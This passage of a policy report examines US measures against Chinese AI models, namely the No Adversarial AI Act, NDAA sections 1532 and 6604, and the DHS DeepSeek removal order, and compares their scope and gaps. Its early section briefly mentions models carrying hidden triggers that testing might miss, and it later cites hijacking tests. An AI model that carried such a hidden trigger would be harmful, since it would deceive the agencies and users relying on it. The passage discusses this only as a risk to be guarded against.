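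The bill would list models by country of origin, so a Chinese model would stay on the list even if it passed every test, and an insecure French model would never be added. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts more weight on what each Chinese system can do (CNAS, 2026). It recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. It also wants security-testing guidelines for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers.

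If checking one model for a hidden trigger takes a month, as Clark estimated, a three-day assessment might well miss one. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) wants to ban Chinese models, including open-source ones, from government devices and extend the ban to contractors.

Origin is a good test of risk for a hosted service, because the provider's location helps determine which government can demand the data. It is a weaker test for downloaded weights, where it mainly guards against hidden behavior that nobody has yet shown in a Chinese model. Ordinary security flaws can appear in a model from any country. An agency could reasonably accept a ban based on origin for sensitive work but find it excessive for a low-risk task on an isolated computer.

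### Tracing derived models

A ban also has to deal with models that other companies have altered. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* warns that downloadable weights could make an outright national ban nearly impossible. The House committees likewise say that altered and renamed copies inside other products are much harder to find than a piece of equipment.

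The use of Chinese open-weight models is difficult to measure. Uren (2026) reports in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* that in August 2026 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, sent 60 percent of American token requests to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures exclude companies that run models on their own computers.

The committees would answer this objection by requiring better records, through their proposed origin standard and bill of materials. The government could get these records more easily as a customer than as a regulator policing every download, because an agency can make disclosure a condition of a contract. Suppliers would still have to know what their products contain and report it truthfully. The No Adversarial AI Act would not require these records, so the objection is stronger against the bill than against the committees'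 later plan.

### Giving up cheap and capable tools

Chinese open-weight models may have matched or overtaken competitors from other countries in capability and adoption, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Experts quoted in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the House investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

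One reply is that, in NIST's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. But newer models have since come out. OpenAI also does not publish GPT-5 mini's weights, so an agency that needed to run a model on its own isolated computers could not use it.

The House committees found that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. This supports the objection, but it does not mean that agencies would have no alternative. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Thinking Machines' Inkling among American open-weight models. Moolenaar and Garbarino have asked President Trump to give American developers of such models access to federal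 computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products.

Losing access to the banned models would probably matter little to an agency that can use a hosted American model, since the strongest models are American. It would matter more to an agency that needs to adapt a cheap model and run it offline. The bill's exceptions would cover some of this work, such as research and testing, but a low price alone would not justify an exception.

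### Free speech

A ban on private use of Chinese AI would raise a First Amendment question, because people use these models to find information and write. Courts have treated bans on use by the public differently from rules for government devices. In November 2023, a federal judge blocked Montana's statewide ban on TikTok, partly on free-speech grounds. The next month, another federal judge upheld Texas's ban on TikTok on state devices and networks, even though it affected professors at public universities.

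The No Adversarial AI Act is closer to the Texas rule. It covers what the government buys and uses for its own work, so a federal employee could still use DeepSeek on a personal phone at home. Free-speech objections are therefore much weaker against this bill than against a ban on private use.

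## The bill's progress and the bans adopted without it

Both versions of the No Adversarial AI Act went to committee on 25 June 2025, and a year later congressional trackers showed no further action on either. On 19 October 2026, Moolenaar still described what the bill would do "if passed", in a statement in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

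Meanwhile, the government banned DeepSeek through two sections of the defense law for 2026, which cover the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and an order from the Department of Homeland Security, which covers civilian agencies. These measures are firmer than the bill, but they apply to far fewer AI products.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

Most bills that go to committee never get a vote, but Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often try to attach their own proposals to it. Krishnamoorthi tried this with the No Adversarial AI Act. His amendment, which the U.S. House dates 27 August 2025, would have added a redraft of the whole Act to the House's defense bill for 2026. The redraft would have applied to every executive agency, not only the Pentagon.

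The attempt failed, and the NDAA that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 contains no government-wide list of adversary AI. However, its section 1532, which contains a ban for the Pentagon, closely resembles parts of the bill. Both use the same definition of artificial intelligence, and the grounds for waiving the Pentagon's ban are almost the same as the bill's four exceptions. Both also take their definition of "scientifically valid research" from a 2002 education law.

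The bill will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it would get a new number and go back to committee.

Both versions of the bill will lose their lead Democrat, because Peters did not run for re-election in 2026 and Krishnamoorthi gave up his House seat to run for the Senate. Rick Scott, the Senate sponsor, whose term runs until January 2031, could reintroduce the bill.

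### What section 1532 bans at the Pentagon

Summaries of section 1532 differ on how much it bans. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. But the statute's text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, bans only AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer outright.

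The confusion probably comes from two similar terms. "Covered artificial intelligence" means AI developed by:

- DeepSeek
- High-Flyer
- an entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports
- an entity in which High-Flyer has at least a 20 percent stake

The term also includes successors to this AI. The secretary of defense had until 17 January 2026, 30 days after enactment, to require its removal from the Pentagon's systems and devices.

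A "covered artificial intelligence company" is a much broader category, which includes any company based in one of the four countries that produces or provides AI models or applications. A company based elsewhere also qualifies if one of those countries has unmitigated ownership, control or influence over it, or if it is on certain US government lists, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But the secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance to remove these companies' AI, and only where the secretary determined that there was a national security risk. Section 1532 therefore bans DeepSeek but lets the secretary decide whether to issue guidance on removing Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi or a Russian model.

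Section 1532 already forbids contractors to use DeepSeek's or High-Flyer's AI in performing a Pentagon contract. If the secretary issues guidance against another company's AI, the ban automatically extends to that AI. Both bans cover only work on the contract, so a defense company could still use DeepSeek to write advertisements for its commercial products. Section 889, the restriction on Huawei equipment, applies much more broadly to what a contractor uses in its own offices.

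The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and other military activities, or "mission critical functions". Unlike the bill, section 1532 does not require notice to Congress of a waiver. It does require the secretary to take the steps he or she considers necessary to reduce the resulting risks, a requirement the bill does not impose on agency heads.

Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek "developed", so it applies to a copy of the weights on a Pentagon server as well as to the hosted service. It is less clear whether the section covers a model that an American company built on those weights, because the company could argue that it developed the new model itself. Anysphere could make a similar argument about Composer 2 under the bill.

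### What section 6604 bans at the intelligence agencies

Section 6604 requires the director of national intelligence to write standards that make intelligence agencies remove DeepSeek. The first version was due within 60 days of enactment, by 16 February 2026, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and research, and rules for reducing the risk when an agency uses an exception.

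This section is narrower than section 1532. It covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", with no reference to models or weights. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights through its own software could argue that it was not using the DeepSeek application. The director could still write standards covering this use, but the section does not clearly require it.

The section is also limited to national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks and systems used for intelligence work but excludes routine business systems such as payroll. It covers national security systems even when a contractor or anyone else operates them for an intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, must also follow section 1532, so the narrower wording matters most for agencies outside the Pentagon, such as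 the CIA.

### The Homeland Security order

Civilian agencies had no comparable ban until Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, dated 24 July 2026. The public learned of it almost three months later, when the department released a notice with the order in an appendix. The Federal Register published the notice on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order in detail.

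The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which the Council recommends removal orders. Someone inside or outside the government first refers a product or supplier to the Council, which then reviews public and nonpublic information, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Mullin acted after reviewing the Council's recommendation and evidence.

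The government issued its first order under this process in 2025, seven years after the law passed. The order excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' purchases and required those agencies to remove its products from their systems, according to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide for contractors by the law firm PilieroMazza. The order did not concern China or AI.

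The DeepSeek order requires civilian agencies to immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also immediately remove these products from their information systems or seek an exception. Until they have finished, the order encourages them to monitor network traffic and add controls against data leaving the agency.

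Both the exclusion and the removal go beyond what the No Adversarial AI Act would require. The bill would let each agency head approve exceptions alone, including a decision to keep DeepSeek after reviewing it, but an agency under this order needs approval from CISA, which is part of Homeland Security. The agency must apply in writing within 60 days, give a "compelling justification", such as harm to its mission-critical functions, and describe any other ways to reduce the risk.

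If the 60 days ran from the order's date, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies presumably received the order in July, so the late notice is more likely to have caused problems for companies that sell to them.

#### Products built on DeepSeek

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This would include an American company's document-search tool that runs on DeepSeek's weights, even if the tool never contacts a server in China. The bill is unclear about such tools, and section 1532 doesn't mention third-party products.

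It is less clear how far the phrase "developed using" extends. A company might train a different model on DeepSeek's answers, or use DeepSeek to write some of the code for an ordinary accounting program. On a broad reading, the phrase could cover both products, although the accounting program would contain no DeepSeek model and send no data to DeepSeek.

The evidence behind the order is strongest for the hosted service. The department cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, its servers in China, Chinese authorities' access to private companies' infrastructure, and security research that found critical vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app. These findings are mostly irrelevant to a copy of the weights running in an American data center. The department addressed the risk from such copies mainly by warning, without presenting it as a finding, that the models "may contain malware or other security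 vulnerabilities". NIST's hijacking tests would have been better evidence for including third-party products.

China's foreign ministry objected that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security", in a statement that TechCrunch reported.

#### What contractors must do

A standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, already extends the order to contractors, who may not supply a banned product or use one to perform a contract the order affects. PilieroMazza adds that contractors must check SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, during the contract. The revised rules in DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* put the prohibition on violating these orders in the same section as the bans on Kaspersky, TikTok and Huawei equipment.

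The order therefore gives contractors a reason to find out which model their software uses, which the bill would not do, but it doesn't make finding out any easier. A company that buys a coding assistant from another supplier may have to take that supplier's word for which model it runs on. Companies can still use DeepSeek outside their government work, because the order does not ban use by private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

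### How the measures compare

| Measure | Agencies | AI covered | Binding or discretionary | Contractors | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act (not passed) | All executive agencies | AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Agencies must consider exclusion and removal, but can decide against them | No direct duties | Agency head approves and notifies OMB and Congress |
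| NDAA section 1532 | The Pentagon | DeepSeek and High-Flyer; potentially other companies tied to the four countries | Binding for DeepSeek and High-Flyer; discretionary for the others | May not use banned AI in performing Pentagon contracts | Secretary of defense approves case by case |
| NDAA section 6604 | Intelligence agencies, on national security systems only | The DeepSeek application and its successors | Binding, through the director of national intelligence's standards | Includes systems they run for intelligence agencies | National security and research |
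| Order 2026-01 | Civilian agencies, except on national security systems and systems for compartmented intelligence | DeepSeek, its affiliates and third-party products built on DeepSeek | Binding | May not supply or use banned products in affected contracts | CISA approves on written request |

The largest gap is in civilian agencies, where none of the three adopted measures bans Chinese models other than DeepSeek. They would not stop the Department of Labor, for example, from running Qwen on its own server or buying a coding tool built on Kimi. The department could refuse such products under its own rules or use section 4713 against a supplier, but it would not have to. The Pentagon could have the same gap, depending on whether its secretary issues guidance about other companies.

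This gap matters because DeepSeek is only one of several popular Chinese developers. Airbnb chose Qwen and Anysphere chose Kimi for their price and performance, and a federal contractor might choose either for the same reasons. An agency's supplier could even respond to a DeepSeek ban by switching to another Chinese model, which would satisfy the order.

None of the three outright bans covers AI from Russia, Iran or North Korea either, unless it is connected to DeepSeek or High-Flyer. This gap probably matters less in practice, because almost all the public evidence of risk concerns Chinese models.

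A third gap involves classified systems. The Homeland Security order exempts civilian agencies' national security systems, section 6604 covers only those that belong to intelligence agencies or that others run for them, and section 1532 applies only to the Pentagon. These bans could therefore miss a classified network that a civilian department runs for non-intelligence purposes, even though they cover ordinary office computers. Departments have their own security rules for such networks, which may well keep DeepSeek out.

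The No Adversarial AI Act would cover all of these cases, because it applies to every executive agency and to AI from all four countries. Moolenaar said in October that it would build on the order by "banning all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems". The bill would not go that far, since an agency head could review Qwen and keep using it.

Homeland Security could close much of the gap without the bill by issuing similar orders against Alibaba, Moonshot and other developers. But it would need a separate order for each company, and the DeepSeek order came 18 months after the company released R1. Foreign ownership alone would not be enough for an order. The case against DeepSeek also relied heavily on its hosted service, so the department might need new evidence against a model that agencies would run only on their own computers.

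### The debate over private use

In July 2026, Engadget, citing CNBC, reported that the US government also wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI, which more of them were adopting to cut costs (Cooper, 2026). Neither the bill nor the three bans could impose such a restriction, because they apply only to government systems and the companies that work on them.

In November, Moolenaar and Garbarino argued for acting early in the foreword to their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone carriers, mostly small rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to have it removed.

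The comparison is a fair warning about dependence, but a company can often switch its software to another model without the site visits needed to replace equipment on rural phone towers. DoorDash's estimate of six months for a single replacement suggests that switching can still be slow.

Some of the report's recommendations appear under the heading "Know What Is Running". Better records of which models companies use would also help agencies enforce the DeepSeek order, and would be much less intrusive than banning private use.

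In October 2026, China drafted export controls on AI technology, which would govern what Chinese companies can send abroad rather than what Americans can use. Even with these controls, China could not recall model weights that people outside the country have already downloaded.
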